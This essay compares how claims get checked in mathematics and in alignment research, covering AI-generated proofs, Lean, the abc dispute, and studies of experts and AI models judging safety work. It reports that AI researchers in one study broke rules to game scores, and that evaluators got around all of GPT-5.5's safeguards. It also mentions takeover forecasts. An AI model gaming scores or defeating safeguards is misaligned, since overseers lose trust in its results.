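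Nearly all of these accounts date from the first days after the release. They come from mathematicians whom journalists happened to ask, so they show how people began to sort the papers, but not how many anyone has since read in full.

### What the advisory group recommended

Before the release, OpenAI took advice from nine mathematicians who call themselves the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). They include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. They take no payment, and Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

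The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to do what authors have always done, which is to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. For results that nobody understands yet, it made a longer list of requests. OpenAI met some of them a week later:

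| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| An independent repository, ideally one that allows comments | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, with a promise to look at alternatives |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | About 42 per cent of the main results |
| Prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Only ten results |
| Time taken and estimated cost for each result | An average for the whole release |
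| An account of how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | The total attempted, without a list of the failures |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing non-profit institutions | A promise to fund workshops and conferences |

Granting the request about failures would help readers decide what to believe. The model failed to solve most of the 4,000 problems, but it may have produced convincing wrong proofs for some of them. Readers who knew how often that happened could estimate much better how likely an unformalized manuscript is to be right. Sutherland also thinks OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve, because "that is how open science works".

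OpenAI disregarded AGMAI's first request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, attacked the release on these grounds. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association's statement called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

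AGMAI's involvement could have misled people into thinking the results had been confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but it had not. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said that its participation did not validate the results and that publication was only a first step towards human understanding.

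### Is solving problems only a proxy?

Twenty-five Fields medallists published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have since signed it. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*).

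The medallists argue that rewarding solutions to famous problems was a good way to reward understanding, because the solver almost always had to understand something new and could teach it to others. An AI company that uses open problems to test its models can produce a solution without anyone learning anything. The medallists fear that mass-produced verdicts of true or false will use up open problems, which give people a reason to develop new ideas. They add that hurried announcements leave no time to cite earlier work, and that ideas from AI will never become part of living mathematics unless mathematicians choose to develop them.

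Supporters of formalization can answer that a certified proof frees experts from the worst part of the job, the risk of spending a year on an argument that fails at the end. That risk discouraged people from reading IUT. With a certified result, experts can study the proofs that look most illuminating and leave the rest to the computer. Mathematicians did roughly this with the Jacobian counterexample, which they confirmed within hours and explained within days.

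The answer is convincing for a single striking result, but much less so for hundreds at once. If a specialist needs three months to understand one of the 150 or so formalized results from October and write a good account of it, the whole set would take nearly 40 years of work. An AI company can produce another set in weeks. Experts could choose which results to explain, but most would go unexplained. That may be acceptable, since mathematicians have always left most published proofs unread. The medallists worry more that nobody may want to write the explanations, because the first proof earns most of the credit.

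Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed this at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly where AI can produce it with little effort. It also recommends that departments give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, for building formal libraries and for partial progress that AI has overtaken. It suggests that job applicants might leave future research plans out of their applications during the transition.

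These proposals would weaken the priority rule, which sociologists and philosophers had mostly treated as a fixed feature of science. They are only recommendations, though, and hiring committees may keep counting theorems. The report also states that authors remain responsible for their claims, even after formal or AI checking. That seems right, since somebody has to vouch for the statement, the citations and the explanation, none of which Lean can check.

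### Why Lean has not settled the abc dispute

Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days by following an exposition that experts had read and accepted for 30 years. Where the text left out a routine step, Claude could fill it in because everyone agreed on what the step was. Mochizuki's papers on inter-universal Teichmüller theory are harder to check this way, because the members of Project LANA are still trying to state the disputed step precisely enough to write it in Lean.

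The choice of definitions could decide the result. A formalizer might adopt the simplified version that Scholze and Stix used, in which the step fails, and Mochizuki would reply that this isn't his theory. Another might define the objects so that the two sizes in dispute are equal from the start. Lean would then accept the step, and critics would reply that the definition had assumed what needed proof. In both cases people would still disagree about what the papers mean, which a proof checker can't decide.

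Skeletal code doesn't solve the problem either. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", then checks the rest and warns that something is missing. A skeleton with a gap at Corollary 3.12 could show that the corollary implies the abc conjecture, but neither side seriously disputes that implication. The skeleton could still be useful because the author would have to write down the exact statement left unproved, which other people could then try to prove or refute.

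Mochizuki's supporters could settle the dispute in their favor by producing a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture involves only whole numbers and their prime factors, so anyone can check that a formal statement of it is correct. It would not matter how strange the definitions used in the proof were or whether anyone else understood them. Critics can't settle the dispute the same way, because failing to formalize a proof doesn't show that it is wrong. They could refute a particular step once somebody had stated it formally, but Mochizuki could still say that they had formalized the wrong step.

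An AI system might also prove the abc conjecture by some unrelated method. Mathematicians would then know that the conjecture is true, but still not whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012. Mathematicians returned to Heegner's paper after others had solved the same problem, but Heegner had used a theory that Birch could learn from an old textbook.

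## Where the incentives of mathematics and alignment research diverge

A proof checked in Lean could settle whether the abc conjecture is true, but formal proof could not settle most alignment theories because they rest on assumptions about future systems. The two fields also differ in who pays for checking and in what can go wrong before someone checks a claim.

| | Mathematics | Alignment research |
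|---|---|---|
| What counts as a verdict | Experts agree that the proof works or fails, or Lean accepts a complete proof | People come to agree about an argument and its assumptions, with experiments only on systems that exist |
| Who pays | Mostly universities, through ordinary salaries | A few grant-makers, public agencies and AI companies |
| Who can judge | A few specialists, or a computer if the proof is formal | People from several disciplines, who may not agree on the question |
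| What a refutation earns | Credit, if the claim was famous | Attention on a forum, occasionally a paper or a fellowship |
| What delay costs | Some years without the result | Possibly all of the theory's value, if the system it describes arrives first |
| What a wrong acceptance costs | Wasted work, most of which others can repair | Wasted work, or an unsafe system in use |

When a mathematician finds a false step, the author has to repair it or withdraw the claim, and colleagues can usually see which has happened. Critics of an alignment theory more often show that an assumption is doubtful, and the author can agree and carry on. Thornley's criticism of the coherence arguments, for example, left open whether advanced systems will maximise expected utility. Critics tend to get less credit for a refutation that leaves the main prediction open.

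University posts also give mathematicians time that isn't assigned to any project. A professor can spend a summer checking a colleague's manuscript, as Nick Katz did with Wiles's, without a funder's permission. An independent alignment researcher on a short grant has often promised the funder new results.

These contrasts have many exceptions. The dispute over inter-universal Teichmüller theory looks much like an alignment dispute, because the two sides disagree about the theory's content. Some alignment claims are ordinary theorems, or experiments that an outsider can repeat in a day. In both fields, a check that finds nothing wrong brings little reward, and a few people do much of the checking.

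Mistakes in mathematics can also hurt people outside it. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages under OCB2, an encryption method that had a published security proof and been an international standard since 2009. Most wrong alignment theories, by contrast, harm only the people who build on them. The false step in Wentworth and Lorell's resampling argument disrupted their own plans, but as far as anyone knows, no company was relying on it.

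### Private and public value

In the threshold model, a checker with 30 months to gain from a correct claim and 6 from a refutation should start a 24-month reading only if the claim has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. But this counts only what the checker gains. Suppose that a correct theory is worth 200 months to everybody together, including the checker, and that a refutation is still worth 6. Checking is worth its cost to the whole community if

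200p + 6(1 − p) > 24

which holds whenever p is above about 0.09. Between 9 and 75 per cent, everybody would gain from a check that no single person has reason to make.

| Chance that the theory is right | Checker's average gain or loss (months) | Everybody's average gain (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −15.6 | 1.4 |
| 30% | −10.8 | 40.2 |
| 50% | −6.0 | 79.0 |
| 75% | 0 | 127.5 |

A funder can remove the disincentive to check a theory by compensating checkers for their loss. If the theory has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the compensation would have to equal about 11 months' work, and everyone together would gain an average of 40 months' work. The funder has to compensate people who confirm a theory as well as those who refute it, so a prize for finding a flaw is not enough.

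In both fields, checkers get only part of the benefit of their work, because anyone can use the verdict. If a mathematician had checked Heegner's paper in 1952, most of the benefit would have gone to people working on elliptic curves decades later. In alignment, the benefit might extend to everyone who lives with advanced AI, and few of them could reward the checker or even know that the check had happened.

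The figure of 200 is invented, though, and is much too high for many claims. If nobody would act differently because a theory is right, checking it is worth little more to others than to the checker.

### What a deadline changes

A deadline widens the gap when waiting for a better-placed reader would lose most of the value. Heegner's proof waited about 15 years, and mathematicians still got a valuable method out of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct theorem loses 2 per cent of its value each year it goes unchecked. A verdict five years late is still worth about 181 of the original 200 months. Now suppose an alignment theory is useful only until somebody builds the system it describes, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year. A verdict five years late is then worth only about 66 months on average. The deadline may not increase the checker's own reward, perhaps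 a publication or a better job, so it may give the checker no extra reason to hurry.

The same deadline also favours quick tests over thorough readings. A 24-month reading has a 36 per cent chance of finishing after the system arrives. That risk lowers the average value of a correct theory to 128 months and raises the community's threshold from 9 to about 15 per cent. A three-month test reduces the value by only about 5 per cent.

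Forecasts differ on how much time is left to check claims. In November 2026 thezvi, in *AI #194*, reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI systems rapidly improving their successors. Paul Christiano saw a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. thezvi thought people had revised their forecasts too far, and advised readers to be prepared for a mostly normal-looking world in 2029. A two-year check begun in December 2026 would finish far too late in Kokotajlo's scenario, but might finish in time if the world still looks normal in 2029.

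AI puts mathematicians under time pressure too, since a model may prove a result while somebody is still checking an earlier attempt. The checker then loses some of the reward, but everybody else still benefits from having the theorem proved.

### The argument from urgency

These differences suggest an argument for checking unlikely alignment theories sooner than equally unlikely proofs:

1. Some alignment theories, if they are right, should change how companies build or use advanced AI.
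2. If companies act on a wrong theory, or ignore a right one, the harm could be very large and impossible to undo.
3. A verdict helps only if it comes before the companies make those decisions.
4. Checkers' own rewards don't reflect the harm, so they leave many such theories unread.
5. A check takes few resources compared with the harm it might prevent.

Researchers and funders should therefore check these theories soon, even if most of them will turn out to be wrong.

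The cases in both fields support the fourth premise well. The first is true of some theories, such as Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown, but work on the foundations of the subject may not affect any company's decisions for years. Many machine-learning researchers would dispute the second, though it requires only that great harm is possible. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if checking theories is also a better use of people's time than other ways of preventing the same harm.

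It is also easy to claim that a theory is important. If an author persuades readers that a theory is worth 2,000 months instead of 200, the probability of being right that it needs to merit checking falls from 9 per cent to just under 1 per cent. An author who says that humanity's survival depends on a theory could demand that people read it even if it is almost certainly wrong. Mathematicians have some protection against this. They had cared about the abc conjecture for a quarter of a century before Mochizuki claimed to have proved it, so nobody had to take his word for its importance. In alignment research, by contrast, theories often come with their own account of why they matter.

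Readers can reasonably ask an author which people would act differently if the theory were right, and how. They can also expect grander claims to be true less often. If one theory would be ten times as valuable as another if it were right, but is only a tenth as likely to be right, the two have about the same expected value.

Checking a theory also takes time away from other work. The threshold of 9 per cent assumes that a month of the checker's other work is worth one month to everybody. If that work is safety research worth three times as much, the threshold rises to 34 per cent. A deadline does not change the threshold if it triples the value of both the theory and everything else an alignment researcher might do. The argument is therefore a weak reason for alignment researchers to drop what they are doing, but a much better reason to hire people whose usual work can wait, such as the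 computer science professors whom Open Philanthropy paid to read MIRI's papers.

Many theories are too vague to check. Suppose that 24 months of reading has only a 40 per cent chance of ending in a verdict, and is otherwise useless. Even with the full 200 months at stake, the theory then needs a 28 per cent chance of being right for the reading to be worthwhile. Jenner, Lang and Chan had to work out what Wentworth was claiming about natural abstractions before they could judge it. Before funding a full check, a funder could pay an author for a few weeks to write down the claim, its assumptions and what would count against it. If the author can't do this, the funder has learned something for very little money.

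Even after these objections, the argument still supports short tests of many unlikely theories. Refuting a theory that nobody believed helps hardly anyone, so suppose it is worth nothing. A theory then needs a 12 per cent chance of being right to justify a 24-month reading straight away. If a three-month test comes first, and it catches 90 per cent of wrong theories and passes every right one, a chance of about 3 per cent is enough. But the saving depends on how accurate the test is, and people's quick judgements of alignment work seem to be far less accurate than that.

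### How well experts judge alignment proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree about which safety experiments are worth doing, and whether AI models can predict their choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers. The scorers had about six minutes per proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

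Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement. It was 49 per cent afterwards, when Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from the other pair. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, where it reached 68 per cent.

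Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are guessing. If one proposal really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53 per cent would then mean that each judge is right about 62 per cent of the time. But a signal that accurate is of little use for finding rare successes, because it raises a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.6 per cent. The 90 per cent signals in the earlier base-rate example raised it to 8 per cent.

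In the recorded discussions, 23 per cent of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21 per cent arose because they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17 per cent because one of them had misread the proposal, a mistake that they would presumably have corrected with more time.

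Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for testing AI models, in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 per cent. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the labels in 60 per cent of cases. This was only narrowly better than guessing, because with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way. Nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

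Fable 5 got 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions right, but it must have got only about four of the other 18 right. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers had discussed the proposals, and the 92 pairs were ones a researcher felt strongly about. The labels also record preferences, so a model could lose points for being right when the researchers were wrong. Still, ten people chosen for their experience could barely agree after reading the proposals alone. Those proposals were for short experiments with stated methods, and theories about systems that don't exist yet are probably harder to judge.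 A useful three-month test would need to involve working through a special case or a consequence of the theory, because first impressions would catch far too few mistakes.

### Work that comes with a score

AI models do much better when somebody can score their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and saw the scores. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

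The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 human researchers who had each published on the relevant fault. The AI systems beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The AI systems cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150.

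The people were at a disadvantage because they had at most eight hours and couldn't see results and try again. The AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It still shows that an AI system can try far more ideas than a person when a computer scores each one.

Numerical scores make work easier to do and to check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people can give scored tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, since anyone can measure the result. Some problems are hard to score this way, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their AI researchers can do nothing about a fault that nobody has built a benchmark for.

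Mathematicians have one test, Lean, that works for any theorem somebody can state formally. Alignment researchers have to build a new test for each problem and argue that it measures the right thing. When Chen and colleagues had AI systems optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so they used three to five. Scoring also encourages cheating. In 39 of 1,601 attempts, an AI system broke the rules, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

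If measurable work keeps getting easier to check, researchers will probably do more of it, and an alignment theory without a benchmark will seem even harder to check by comparison. frmsaul expects automation to free people to study threats and design new measurements. That would help only if somebody pays them to do it and credits them for work without a score.

### Funders and employers

In alignment research, a few organisations pay for much of the checking, and the form of their support affects which theories get checked. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, the research group Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each was for experiments by one or two people over four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. A theory that takes two years to learn would not fit such a fellowship,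 even if all the staff thought it important.

Fellowships are a reasonable way to train new alignment researchers, and mathematics also has funders with particular interests. Nobuo Kawakami, for example, has paid for much of the recent scrutiny of Mochizuki's proof. But a mathematician with a permanent university job can ignore Kawakami's priorities more freely than an alignment researcher who needs another fellowship in four months can ignore a funder's.

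Companies also assess theories and methods that bear on their own products. In one part of their study at Anthropic, Chen and Kirchner used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic would benefit if people believed its models could align their successors. Chen and Kirchner do report the cheating, however, and warn that the result covers only ten faults. Baig and colleagues, who also worked through Anthropic, reported that the company's Opus 5 was near chance at judging research. So employees can publish unflattering results, but outsiders don't know which studies a company has chosen not to publish.

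A company can also prevent a check by withholding access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute found a way around all of OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the final version. The October mathematics manuscripts also came from a model that OpenAI had not released, but outsiders could check them for mistakes because each argument was written out.

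The GPT-5.5 case shows that access affects whether outsiders can check a safeguard, but it does not show that money determines which theories researchers examine. Other fields provide better evidence of that. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and found that companies tended to favour questions about products and activities they could sell. Alignment research could easily have the same problem, but many of its funders are charities and public agencies, so the effect may differ in size.

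Funding seems to decide who has time to check claims. Thornley, Harwood and the professors who reviewed MIRI's papers were all paid for at least part of their work. Funders could provide better evidence by listing the theories they considered but decided not to have checked.
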